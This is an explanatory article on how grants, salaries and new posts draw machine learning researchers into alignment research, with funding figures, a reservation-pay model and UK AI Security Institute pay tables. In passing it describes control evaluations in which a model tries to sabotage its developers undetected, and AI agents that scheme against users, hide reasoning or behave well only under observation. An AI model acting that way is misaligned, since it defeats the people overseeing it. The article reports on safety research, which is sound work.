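# Funding, salaries and new jobs as reasons machine learning researchers move into alignment research

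## How can money or a job opening change what a researcher works on?

Alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even as the systems become more capable. It is part of AI safety research, which also includes testing for dangerous capabilities and making systems robust to unusual or hostile inputs. Since about 2022, foundations, AI companies and governments have created many paid positions in alignment research. Some of the people who took them had worked on other topics in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Outsiders can't easily tell why they moved. A researcher may have come to believe that advanced AI is dangerous, may have believed it for years and lacked only a salary, or may simply have been offered a good job. A funder who wants more alignment researchers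 should spend money differently in each case.

### What alignment researchers do, and who pays them

Researchers define alignment differently. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the aim as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values". It adds that current work mostly concerns behaviour and that other authors use different definitions. Its test for technical safety research as a whole is whether the work makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Anyone counting people who move into the field has to choose a definition first.

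Much of the day-to-day work in alignment research resembles other machine learning. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract, and counted 2,182 safety papers, about 3%, under a fairly narrow definition. About 72% of those safety papers are about interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find out how it fails) or alignment training (adjusting a model's behaviour towards what people want).

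Other alignment work has fewer parallels elsewhere. In a control evaluation, one team directs an AI model to try to sabotage its developers without getting caught, while another team designs the safeguards. The result depends on whether the sabotage succeeds. Open Philanthropy (2025), a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, marked control evaluations as one of its favourite topics in a request for proposals, a public call for research projects on topics the funder has named. Silva counted only two papers in six years with control as their main subject. The count leaves out work that never reached those ten conferences, but the foundation was still offering money for a topic that very few published researchers had taken up.

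Most machine learning researchers do not work on alignment. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, lists computer vision, robotics, health and biotechnology, sustainability, optimisation and theory among the topics in its *Call For Papers 2026* (2026). The list has no separate entry for safety or alignment, though the organisers accept work on topics outside it.

Four kinds of organisation pay for alignment research. Universities employ professors and students who work on it, often with outside grants. Nonprofits and foundations make grants or run their own research groups. Companies that build AI employ safety teams and sometimes fund outside researchers, as do governments. These groups also pool their money. The UK AI Security Institute, in *The Alignment Project*, describes a fund supported by the British, Canadian and Australian governments, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic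 and Microsoft, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects.

Here, an opening means any paid place to do alignment research, whether a post, a fellowship or a grant. A switch is a move into alignment by someone who already does machine learning research on other topics. A student who starts out in alignment is an entrant. The difference matters because many openings are available to both switchers and entrants, and funders seldom separate the two when they list recipients.

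### Four things money can do

Money can let researchers do work they already wanted to do. A computer vision researcher might have worried about advanced AI for years and read alignment papers at the weekend, but have a mortgage and need a salary. She already wants to move and only needs an employer or a funder. A grant would let her work on alignment full time without changing her opinions, though to an observer her move would look the same as that of someone who had just been persuaded.

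Money can also compensate researchers for the switching cost of changing topic, meaning the expertise, reputation, publications and time they lose. A roboticist who moves to interpretability, for example, can use little of what she learned in ten years about which experiments fail. Reviewers and hiring committees know her for her old subject, and her first papers on the new one come slowly. Economists have measured switching costs among scientists in other fields. Some of these losses can be reduced without paying the researcher. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a recruiting document for mathematicians, is arranged by mathematical field so that an algebraist can turn straight to algebra problems that need no background in AI safety. It offers interesting problems and a case for their importance, but no salary. In Silva's data, 97% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream machine learning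 and language-processing conferences, which also lowers the switching cost because researchers can keep publishing where their colleagues already look.

Funding can also give researchers computing power and access to the most capable models. Much alignment research consists of experiments on large models, and a university group may have neither the hardware nor the usage credits to run them. The Alignment Project included £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, launched in December 2023, offered graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The second half isn't personal income, but it may decide what a student works on, and it could also attract someone whose main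 interest is the computing.

Finally, money can draw someone who has no view on AI risk. OpenAI's $10 million grant programme required no prior experience of alignment, and the company said it wanted to support people working on the subject for the first time. A researcher in optimisation could apply because the problems looked tractable and the grant was large. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) goes further and proposes identifying capable staff at IT consulting firms and directing them to alignment tasks. These consultants would work on alignment because they were assigned to it, largely regardless of their beliefs about AI.

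One opening can do several of these things at once, and it can also change minds. OpenAI explained its grants by writing that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within ten years and could pose large risks. Someone who applied after reading that may have responded to the money, to the argument, or to the news that a leading company took the problem seriously enough to fund work on it, and might not be able to say which.

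### A model of the choice

Economists' standard way to put such motives on one scale is the reservation wage, which CORE Econ's textbook unit *The firm and its employees* defines as the lowest wage at which a worker would take up a new job. It depends on her next best option. In the textbook's example, that option is to stay unemployed and keep searching, so the wage depends on unemployment benefits, how she would spend the time, and how long a better offer might take. A machine learning researcher's next best option is usually the job she has. "Reservation pay" is a better name here for the lowest pay at which a given researcher would take a given job, since fellowships and grants are not quite wages.

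Express everything in dollars a year. Let *P* be the pay in the alignment job and *W* the pay in the current one. Let *I* be the pay she would give up because the new research interests her more (a negative number if it interests her less), and *M* the pay she would give up because the work seems important. Let *C* be the switching cost, spread over the years that the job lasts. She moves if

*P* + *I* + *M* ≥ *W* + *C*.

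Her reservation pay *R* is the value of *P* at which the two sides are equal:

*R* = *W* + *C* − *I* − *M*.

Beliefs about AI risk affect *R* through *M*. Suppose *M* = *b* × *v*, where *b* is the probability she gives to advanced AI doing grave harm unless researchers solve alignment, and *v* is the yearly pay she would sacrifice to work on the problem if she were certain of it. Then *R* falls by 1% of *v* for each percentage point that *b* rises. As a hypothetical example, say she earns $180,000, her switching cost is $50,000 a year, the new research is worth an extra $10,000 to her, and *v* is $200,000. If she puts the risk at 10%, *M* is $20,000 and her reservation pay is $200,000. If she raises her estimate to 30%, *M* rises to $60,000 and her reservation pay drops to $160,000.

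This depends heavily on *v*. A researcher who thinks the danger is real but that her own work could do nothing about it has a *v* near zero, and no increase in *b* will move her. Levine says that until there is a sound science of AI, the safest path may be not to build superhuman systems at all. Someone who takes that view seriously might respond to a stronger belief in AI risk by campaigning for a ban. For her, a job at a company that builds the most capable models could even have a negative *v*, and a stronger belief would then raise her reservation pay there.

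How long the opening lasts also matters, because most of the switching cost falls at the start while pay arrives every year. The $50,000 above could be a one-off loss of $150,000 spread over a three-year post. If the same researcher considers a one-year grant with nothing promised afterwards, the whole loss falls in that year and her reservation pay rises from $200,000 to $300,000. A one-year fellowship is a far better offer to a student, who loses less by switching, than to an established scientist.

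There is evidence from outside AI that people accept lower pay for work that interests them. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* examines postdoctoral biologists who held several job offers at once. Employers that let researchers pursue and publish their own agenda offered the same person less than employers that did not. The pattern depends on comparing offers made to the same person, because firms that allow this freedom may also hire the strongest scientists, who are paid more everywhere. This suggests that an alignment post with freedom to publish can pay less than a secretive one and still attract the same researcher.

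*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) supports the importance term. Burbano recruited people for short jobs through two online marketplaces, told some of them about the employer's social responsibility, and observed the payment they would accept. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. In one marketplace, the message lowered average pay demands only slightly, although the best performers gave up the premium they would otherwise have asked for. In the other, workers who read the message bid 44% less for the same job. The effect is in the direction the model predicts, but its size should not be assumed to apply to researchers moving into alignment, because a short online task does not put anyone's career at risk and a general message about a good employer is very different from a belief about dangerous AI.

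Meaningful work may not lower everyone's pay demands. The economics presentation *Work Meaning and Fair Wages* uses a model in which workers accept a job if pay plus the value of its meaning, minus the burden of effort, exceeds the value of the alternative. In the model, workers are also less satisfied when pay differs from what they consider fair. The study based on this model aims to measure how many workers ask for less pay when work is more meaningful and how many ask for more. An alignment researcher could well reason that if the work matters so much, the people who want it done should pay properly for it.

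### Ten researchers

In an invented example, ten machine learning researchers are able to do alignment work but none is doing it. Their reservation pay, the lowest pay at which each would move into alignment, runs from $100,000 to $280,000 in steps of $20,000. If employers offer everyone $200,000, the six researchers with reservation pay of $200,000 or less are willing to move.

| Places | Pay offered | Beliefs about AI risk | Willing | Move | Places left empty |
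|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $200,000 | unchanged | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | $200,000 | unchanged | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | $200,000 | unchanged | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | $240,000 | unchanged | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | $200,000 | stronger; reservation pay falls by $40,000 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Suppose six researchers want to move into alignment research, but employers have only three places. Adding two more places would let five move instead of three, an increase of two-thirds, without anyone changing their mind. When there are too few places, a higher salary doesn't help. Employers could offer $300,000 for each of the three places and would still hire only three researchers, though more people would apply. Those hired need not be the most committed, because employers choose on other grounds, such as skill.

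With eight places, two stay empty, now because too few people will come for $200,000. The two nearest candidates would come for no less than $220,000 and $240,000, so employers can fill all eight places by offering $240,000. This is expensive if everyone must earn the same. Six researchers at $200,000 cost $1.2 million a year and eight at $240,000 cost $1.92 million, so the two newcomers add $720,000, or $360,000 each. Of the $720,000, $240,000 goes on raises for the six who had already agreed to come. Topping up only the two reluctant candidates, by $20,000 and $40,000, would be much cheaper, if employers could tell who they were. A grant that pays towards the cost of changing topic is one attempt at this, since the people who need it most are those who would lose the most by switching.

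The other remedy is persuasion. Suppose a warning from a respected scientist, or a frightening incident, lowers the minimum salary each candidate would accept by $40,000. The candidates who had held out for $220,000 and $240,000 will now come for $180,000 and $200,000, and all eight places fill at the old salary. This is the case of too little belief, but before either remedy it looks the same as the case of too little pay, because in both cases two places are empty and two people would take them on slightly better terms. Whether the pay is too low or the conviction too weak depends on which one somebody could change.

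Eight researchers end up in alignment in both cases, so counting them cannot separate the effect of pay from the effect of belief. Their names would help only if persuasion worked unevenly, because otherwise the same eight people move. If an argument won over only the two most reluctant researchers, it might lower the minimum pay each would accept by $80,000, to $180,000 and $200,000. All eight places would still be filled, but those two would replace the candidates who had wanted $220,000 and $240,000. To tell the cases apart, an observer needs to know what employers offered, how many suitable applicants they turned away, how long places stood empty, and what the people who moved believed beforehand. Even that may not be enough for the years since 2022, because job openings and public alarm about AI rose together.

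The arithmetic also assumes that all ten can do the job. *How much technical talent is there?* starts from the premise that they often cannot. Its introduction describes access to technical talent as the bottleneck for safety and alignment work, and claims that few organisations outside a handful of leading companies and academic groups can do the difficult parts at speed. If that is right, places can stay empty even when willing researchers apply. Suppose that only four of the six willing researchers had the skills. Only four of the eight places would be filled, and a warning about AI or a larger salary would fill a fifth only if it persuaded a qualified researcher among the four who had wanted more than $200,000.

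## What do alignment grants pay for, and whom do they reach?

Alignment grants usually go to a university or a nonprofit, which spends the money on students, staff and computing. Unlike a job offer, a grant seldom comes with a salary that a researcher can compare with her current pay, and the professor who applied may earn no more than before. She may change what she works on, or she may continue the same research with a new funder. Funders publish a good deal about what their money buys but much less about whether it changed anyone's research.

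### From a 300-word form to an award

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical AI safety research within five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) divides the subject into 21 areas. Staff marked eight as favourites, most of them involving experiments on large language models. They set a high bar for three others: designing more transparent models, thinking through the risks of powerful AI, and inventing entirely new ways to align superintelligence. Researchers who already trained and tested language models could apply those skills directly to a favoured topic, while a philosopher or a theorist with a radical idea had worse odds. The staff acknowledged that their list leaned towards areas their own evaluators knew.

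To apply, a researcher sent in a 300-word description of the project, and the foundation aimed to answer within two weeks. If the staff liked the idea, they asked for a research plan, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, they would usually need only these and a short video call to decide, and they aimed to do so within about two months of receiving the full proposal. Legal checks came before any payment. Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million.

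Open Philanthropy's staff encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, and suggested a separate reading order for anyone new to the field. Open Philanthropy also published a guide with about a hundred example projects and links to hundreds of papers and blog posts, which it hoped would help technical people get started in alignment. The guide makes switching fields a little easier, because a newcomer no longer has to spend months finding out which problems are still open, but it doesn't make up for the reputation she leaves behind in her old subject.

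The bar for the form was so low that the foundation could learn little from an application about whether the applicant meant to move. Staff said applicants didn't need to know whether they would accept the money, and gave the example of a researcher who asks for funds to set up a university lab while thinking that she might go into industry instead. The announcement described the call as partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was for funding (Open Philanthropy, 2025). Even a large number of applications would therefore show interest in money for safety research, but would overstate how many people were ready to leave another subject for it.

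The foundation then spent more than planned, at least on its technical work as a whole. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the call "helped" to raise technical AI safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. That total covers the whole programme, including renewals and grants that staff arranged without an open call. If the call spent exactly the planned $40 million, it accounted for a little over a third of the $111 million increase. The figures also don't separate researchers new to alignment from those who already worked on it, so the number who switched can't be worked out from them. Staff behind the call said they had seen "many researchers" switch into safety over the previous few years, but gave no number.

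### What the money buys

University grants often go largely to graduate students. Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner, records one award made under the call in *Michigan State University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques*. The award gave $484,000 over two years to three professors at three universities and three graduate students to work on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge, such as how to exploit a software flaw, from a trained model. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* (2025) records a similar award of $584,108 over two years for research led by two professors.

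The Michigan State grant works out at $242,000 a year, or about $81,000 per student if the three students took all of it. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), a review of an older programme, staff remarked that $60,000 a year was less than they would expect one graduate student to cost. Costs have surely risen since, so the students probably use up most of the money. American universities commonly pay professors for nine months of the year, and a grant can cover some of the summer, but there can't be much left for three summer salaries. The award therefore adds little to the professors' income, but it can change the subject on which three students spend two years of their training.

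Other grants pay no salaries. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes a grant of $2,587,634 over three years to buy computing power for Jacob Steinhardt's lab, more than five times the Michigan State sum. The 2025 call also offered money for access to commercial models and for companies that collect human data. Staff expected to decide some of those requests faster than the rest.

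New professors and people still looking for a faculty job could ask the foundation for a start-up package, which is money to buy equipment and hire a lab's first students. This may be one of the easier times to influence a researcher's direction, because she has few students to retrain and is choosing the lab's subject anyway. Her first students' projects also tend to shape what the lab can do next.

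The call suited individuals who wanted to leave a job and study alignment on their own less well. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), an earlier copy of the call, pointed them to a separate programme of career development and transition funding. Other sources for individuals are small. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest whose figures are often best guesses from public information, reports that the Long-Term Future Fund gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, and warns that its payments may be late because the fund is in transition.

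The largest sums go to organisations. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is larger than the foundation's total technical safety grants in 2025. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, is to get more than $70 million over two years. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, received over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). These grants create jobs, so a machine learning researcher may be paid with foundation money without ever applying for a grant.

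It can also affect the size of that salary. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to budget for more computing and for "higher salaries to compete for top talent". In terms of the earlier model, the foundation is raising both the pay on offer, *P*, and the number of places. Berger says that some of the people his foundation tries to hire as grantmakers could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at big AI companies, and that the foundation won't match that.

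Some of the earliest money went into training. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to the programme that became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), then a side project of some Stanford-affiliated students who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows. By Berger's account it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars, admits 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. That last figure doesn't show how many people the programme brought into the field, because such a selective programme can pick applicants who were already determined to enter it, some of whom would have found another way in.

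### When the grant ends

Project grants under the 2025 call were to last between six months and two years. For the researcher in the earlier example, who would lose $150,000 by switching, a two-year grant spreads the loss to $75,000 a year and makes her reservation pay $225,000. This assumes she gives up her job. A tenured professor keeps her job and university salary, and can return to her old subject when the grant ends, having lost mostly time. Grants are therefore a cheap way to get professors to try alignment, but being able to return easily gives them less reason to stay.

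The length of a grant matters more to a doctoral student. A two-year grant covers less than half of a typical American doctorate, so she needs a second grant or a supervisor willing to pay for the rest from other funds. If those funds are for computer vision, she may well finish her thesis in that field.

One-year grants can add to the uncertainty. In the programme that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2017, most projects ran for several years, but funding rules meant that researchers received a series of one-year grants. Some of them said that longer grants would make it easier to plan hires and to get their universities to approve those plans. The reviewers called this a minor lesson, but it may matter more to someone deciding whether to leave a secure subject, because a promise of funding for next year is less certain than a grant already made.

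Researchers who do well can often expect more funding. Steinhardt's computing grant followed support that he received in March 2022. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is getting $68 million over three years, more than double what the foundation gave it in the previous four years. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from spring 2026, lists renewals among the three main things that Coefficient Giving's AI staff fund, with a focus on expanding the best performers. It would be just as useful to know what happened to people whose grants the foundation did not renew, since any who went back to their old fields after two years had switched only while they were funded.

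### New direction, or work already under way?

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for research proposals on making AI "robust and beneficial". Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, and 37 projects won grants. Open Philanthropy staff reviewed the projects about a year and a half after they began. Their 2017 review is valuable because they tried to work out what would have happened without the money.

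The staff thought nine projects, roughly a quarter of the total, were promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Four more seemed particularly likely to help the field grow. Eight grants went to people and organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, and the staff thought these recipients somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects anyway. They thought the same about at least some of six projects on policy and strategy. The staff had not examined the projects in depth and stressed that they had little confidence in these judgements.

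Open Philanthropy's own contribution made a difference to fewer projects. The institute would have run its programme regardless, and only about eight of the 37 projects fell below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to join. Some of those eight might still have been funded through cuts to other grants. After a year, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

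The reviewers came away more concerned about proposals that addressed safety in name while the researchers continued "other work that the researchers would have carried out anyway". The same concern applies to every programme since. Much safety research resembles other machine learning research, so a researcher can describe the same experiment as a study of reliability to one funder and as a study of misaligned AI to another, and may sincerely believe both descriptions.

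In 2025 the foundation's staff warned applicants that they might have to connect their proposals to its stated motivations, chiefly the fear of AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. Such a requirement screens out people who can't make the connection, but not those who write well about misalignment and then do the work they had already planned. A better test is to compare what recipients did before the award with what the award pays for, and a few records are available to begin that comparison.

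The closest example of a grant for switching fields is the $500,000 over four years that Open Philanthropy recommended to Princeton University. It was meant to help two of Professor Elad Hazan's graduate students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen, "explore transitioning" to AI alignment through research, teaching and developing a course. They had been working on optimisation algorithms, the methods by which computers search for the best solution to a problem. The grant is unusually clear about both its purpose and the students' earlier subject. But it only funded exploring the move, so the students could decide against alignment after four years and still have done what the grant was for.

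Emma Pierson's $499,597 award at Berkeley extends her earlier work with sparse autoencoders to the behaviour of the most capable AI models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a larger model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can recognise. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* (2025), Pierson had used the technique on text such as restaurant reviews to find features that predicted customers' star ratings, and had then used a language model to turn those features into hypotheses that people could test. Applying the same method to a new subject takes far less work than starting again.

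The Michigan State team is a similar case. One of its three professors, Mingyi Hong of the University of Minnesota, works on optimisation, and his group, OptimAI Lab (2025), announced the grant under a title that includes "Advancing Optimization Foundations for Machine Unlearning". The team is thus applying the mathematics of optimisation to a safety problem. Deleting a model's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to a terrorist, but it does not make the model pursue what its users intend, so the grant supports AI safety research that lies mostly outside alignment. Researchers also study unlearning to protect privacy by removing a person's data from a model, and a team like this one could plausibly have found other funders for related work.

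Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin also stayed close to his own field. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety* (2025), a copy of the foundation's grant record, lists a grant of $1,650,000 over three years for research combining AI safety with computational complexity, the theory of how hard problems are for computers to solve.

The grant did not change Steinhardt's research subject. He had organised a workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2016 with money from the Future of Life Institute programme, and he was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers on AI safety at the time of the 2017 review. By 2025 he did not need a salary or any persuasion to work on alignment. The computing power lets his lab run experiments it couldn't otherwise afford, so the grant may lead to more alignment research without adding any alignment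 researchers.

| Recipient | Award | Per year | Purpose | Relation to earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two doctoral students, Princeton | $500,000 over 4 years | $125,000 | Explore alignment; teaching | New direction |
| Emma Pierson, Berkeley | $499,597 over 3 years | $167,000 | Behaviour of the most capable models | Same method, new subject |
| Three professors and three students, Michigan State and two other universities | $484,000 over 2 years | $242,000 | Robust unlearning | Optimisation tools applied to a safety problem |
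| Scott Aaronson, Texas | $1,650,000 over 3 years | $550,000 | AI safety and complexity theory | Own field joined to safety |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | $2,587,634 over 3 years | $863,000 | Computing power | Work already under way |

These five awards were not drawn at random and are too few to represent the more than 200 made. Among them, the students who were furthest from alignment received the least per year and the established safety researcher received the most. That is almost the opposite of what a funder would choose if it wanted only to bring new people into the field. Computing costs more than supporting students, so the dollars awarded are a poor guide to the number of people who moved.

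Counting awards isn't much better, because one researcher can hold several. TDAI (2025), the data analytics institute at Ohio State University, announced in September that Huan Sun, a computer scientist there, had won two grants under the 2025 call. One is for studying computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer on someone's behalf and can act against that person's intentions even when the instructions are harmless. Three months earlier, TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) had reported that Schmidt Sciences had chosen her for its own safety programme. A tally of awards would count her three times, and both funders could list her as someone they had supported.

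### OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund

Other funders have reached out to newcomers even more openly. OpenAI launched its Superalignment Fast Grants with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and did not require applicants to have experience in alignment. Besides the student fellowships, it offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline. Its suggested topics included weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable model is trained on a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people trying to supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. A graduate student who knows how to train language models could start work on that topic within weeks.

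The $10 million would have paid for only 66 students if spent entirely on fellowships, or five of the largest grants. The terms favoured people new to alignment, so the programme is more likely to have caused researchers to switch fields than one that simply rewards good proposals. But students with funded doctoral places already had stipends and would have continued doing research anyway, so the fellowship could change only their topic and their access to computing. It lasted one year, after which they depended on their supervisors again. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, five months after the programme's launch, so fellows who hoped to join that team afterwards could not.

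Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy also fund Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mostly supports university research. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts its AI safety giving in 2025 at $10 million across 27 grants, an average of about $370,000. It gives a rough estimate of $20 million for 2026, because the foundation had not published the total for its earlier call that year. Two people work on the programme. According to the bulletin, the foundation's wider AI portfolio focuses on beneficial AI in a broad sense and on accelerating AI capabilities, with safety as one part. Most applicants to such a foundation will already have a university post, so the grants tend to affect what professors and their students study and do little for someone who needs a salary before she can leave a company.

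Schmidt Sciences also contributes to FAR.AI, the UK's Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund, which makes it hard to add up the field's budget without counting some money twice. The bulletin includes the same warning about its own table.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropists in late 2023, with more than $10 million. The four companies were the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. The forum took over the fund after its previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

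Several of the recipients, including FAR.AI and Apollo Research, were established safety organisations that would very probably have continued working on safety without this money. Many of the projects concern biological or computer security, in line with the fund's calls. Only a few come close to alignment, including Apollo's project to build monitors that detect AI agents scheming against their users. The fund's clearest evidence about what would have happened without the grants is its rejection rate. Roughly nine in ten proposals failed, so far more teams were willing to do safety research than the fund supported. Working out what the grants changed would require finding out what the rejected teams did next. If most of them did the same research with other money, the grants led to very little new work.

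### From open calls to recruiting founders

Funding has grown a great deal since these programmes began. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and drawing them into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. The 2025 figure is far above Berger's $157 million because it also includes security and fieldbuilding. Only part of each total pays for alignment research.

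By 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI teams were spending more of their time deciding which organisations ought to exist and then looking for people to start them. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, a separate call for work on rules and institutions, closed in January 2026 so that staff could search for gaps themselves. *Project Tailwind* is still a public call, but it seeks founders, with a team of talent scouts and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful one. The foundation thinks many suitable founders work at the companies that build the most capable AI. Someone who leaves such a company to start a safety organisation may already have been working on safety, in which case she is changing employers but not fields.

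In the quickest example, the foundation approved $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. The grant will help Jacob Tsimerman, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Levine had offered mathematicians interesting problems but no salary in the recruiting document, and the institute can offer both. Its recruits would not count as switchers, since they come from outside machine learning, but they would face the same kind of choice.

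Coefficient Giving's staff give two explanations for moving away from open calls when more money is available. The foundation's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports a shortage of promising applications for most of the activities that funders would like to support. Yet in a hiring notice, Coefficient Giving (2026) reports having more promising funding opportunities than its staff can evaluate, and says that its biggest bottleneck is "people, not funding". Both can be true if the good applications are concentrated in some areas while others attract none. The foundation's grantmakers each handle an average of $10 million or more a year, and finding a founder for a missing project takes much more of their time per dollar than reading a proposal.

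A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* questioned whether staff time is the obstacle. He named five organisations that he believed could each usefully absorb another $10 million, and asked why money should go unspent while they had room for it. A member of the foundation's staff gave several reasons, only one of which was a shortage of staff. Some organisations want to depend less on a single funder, others could use more money but not well enough to meet the foundation's threshold, and some were waiting for a grantmaker to have time. Both were discussing organisations that already employ safety researchers, so their argument is about how fast to expand those organisations and has little bearing on researchers elsewhere in machine learning who might want to move.

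The open call may return. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places for junior grantmakers, who may help the foundation's technical team write sections of future calls. Until one opens, a machine learning researcher who doesn't want to start an organisation is more likely to come across this money through a job advertisement from an organisation like Redwood or Resolution than through a grant in her own name.

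## How do government AI institutes compete for researchers?

Governments also employ AI safety researchers, but pay them far less than the companies whose models they examine. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has its own pay and hiring arrangements to narrow the gap. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many of them do safety research outside alignment, testing whether AI models will help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Other teams work on alignment or closely related questions, such as whether a model behaves differently when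 it recognises a test.

### Pay above the usual scale

The institute divides technical salaries into a base and a "technical allowance". The base seems to follow ordinary civil service pay, and the allowance raises the total enough that it might attract a machine learning researcher. According to the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, staff receive the allowance in their normal pay packet and can spend it as they like. The institute also places these jobs outside the government's usual pay framework for digital, data and technology specialists.

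In early 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement for its misuse team listed a salary of £65,000 to £75,000 at the lowest level, made up of a £35,720 base and an allowance of £29,280 to £39,280. The institute also paid 28.97% of the base, about £10,350 a year, into the employee's pension, but nothing on the allowance. The same rate on the whole £65,000 would have come to about £18,800.

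Those figures are already out of date. In the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed on 30 September 2026, the lowest base salary had risen by £4,130 to £39,850. The allowance had fallen by the same amount, so a new recruit's total salary still started at £65,000, and the only gain was about £1,200 a year in pension contributions. The salary ranges at the other levels had not changed either. The increase in civil service base pay therefore did almost nothing to make the institute's offers more competitive.

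| Level | Salary | Base | Allowance | Employer's pension contribution (28.97% of base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

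Few recruits are likely to start at the top of the pay scale. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute was hiring for its Model Transparency team, which studies whether AI models hide their reasoning or behave well only under observation. According to its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, the institute expected to appoint at level 4, or possibly level 5 for an exceptional candidate. Level 4 pays about $114,000 to $128,000 at the exchange rate The New York Times used.

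The researcher in the earlier example, who earns $180,000, would accept $120,000 only if she put the risk from advanced AI at 50% or more. At the institute's ceiling of about $195,000, a risk of 12.5% would be enough. If she already earned $1 million at an AI company, she would turn down the ceiling salary even if she were certain of the danger, because in the example certainty adds only $200,000 a year to what the job is worth to her.

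Yet many of the institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, The New York Times reported. If so, they must value the work far more than she does, or get something else from the job. It isn't clear how many had firm offers and how many could probably have got them. The financial sacrifice of the institute's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, is easier to check. He sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 its value could soon reach $900 billion.

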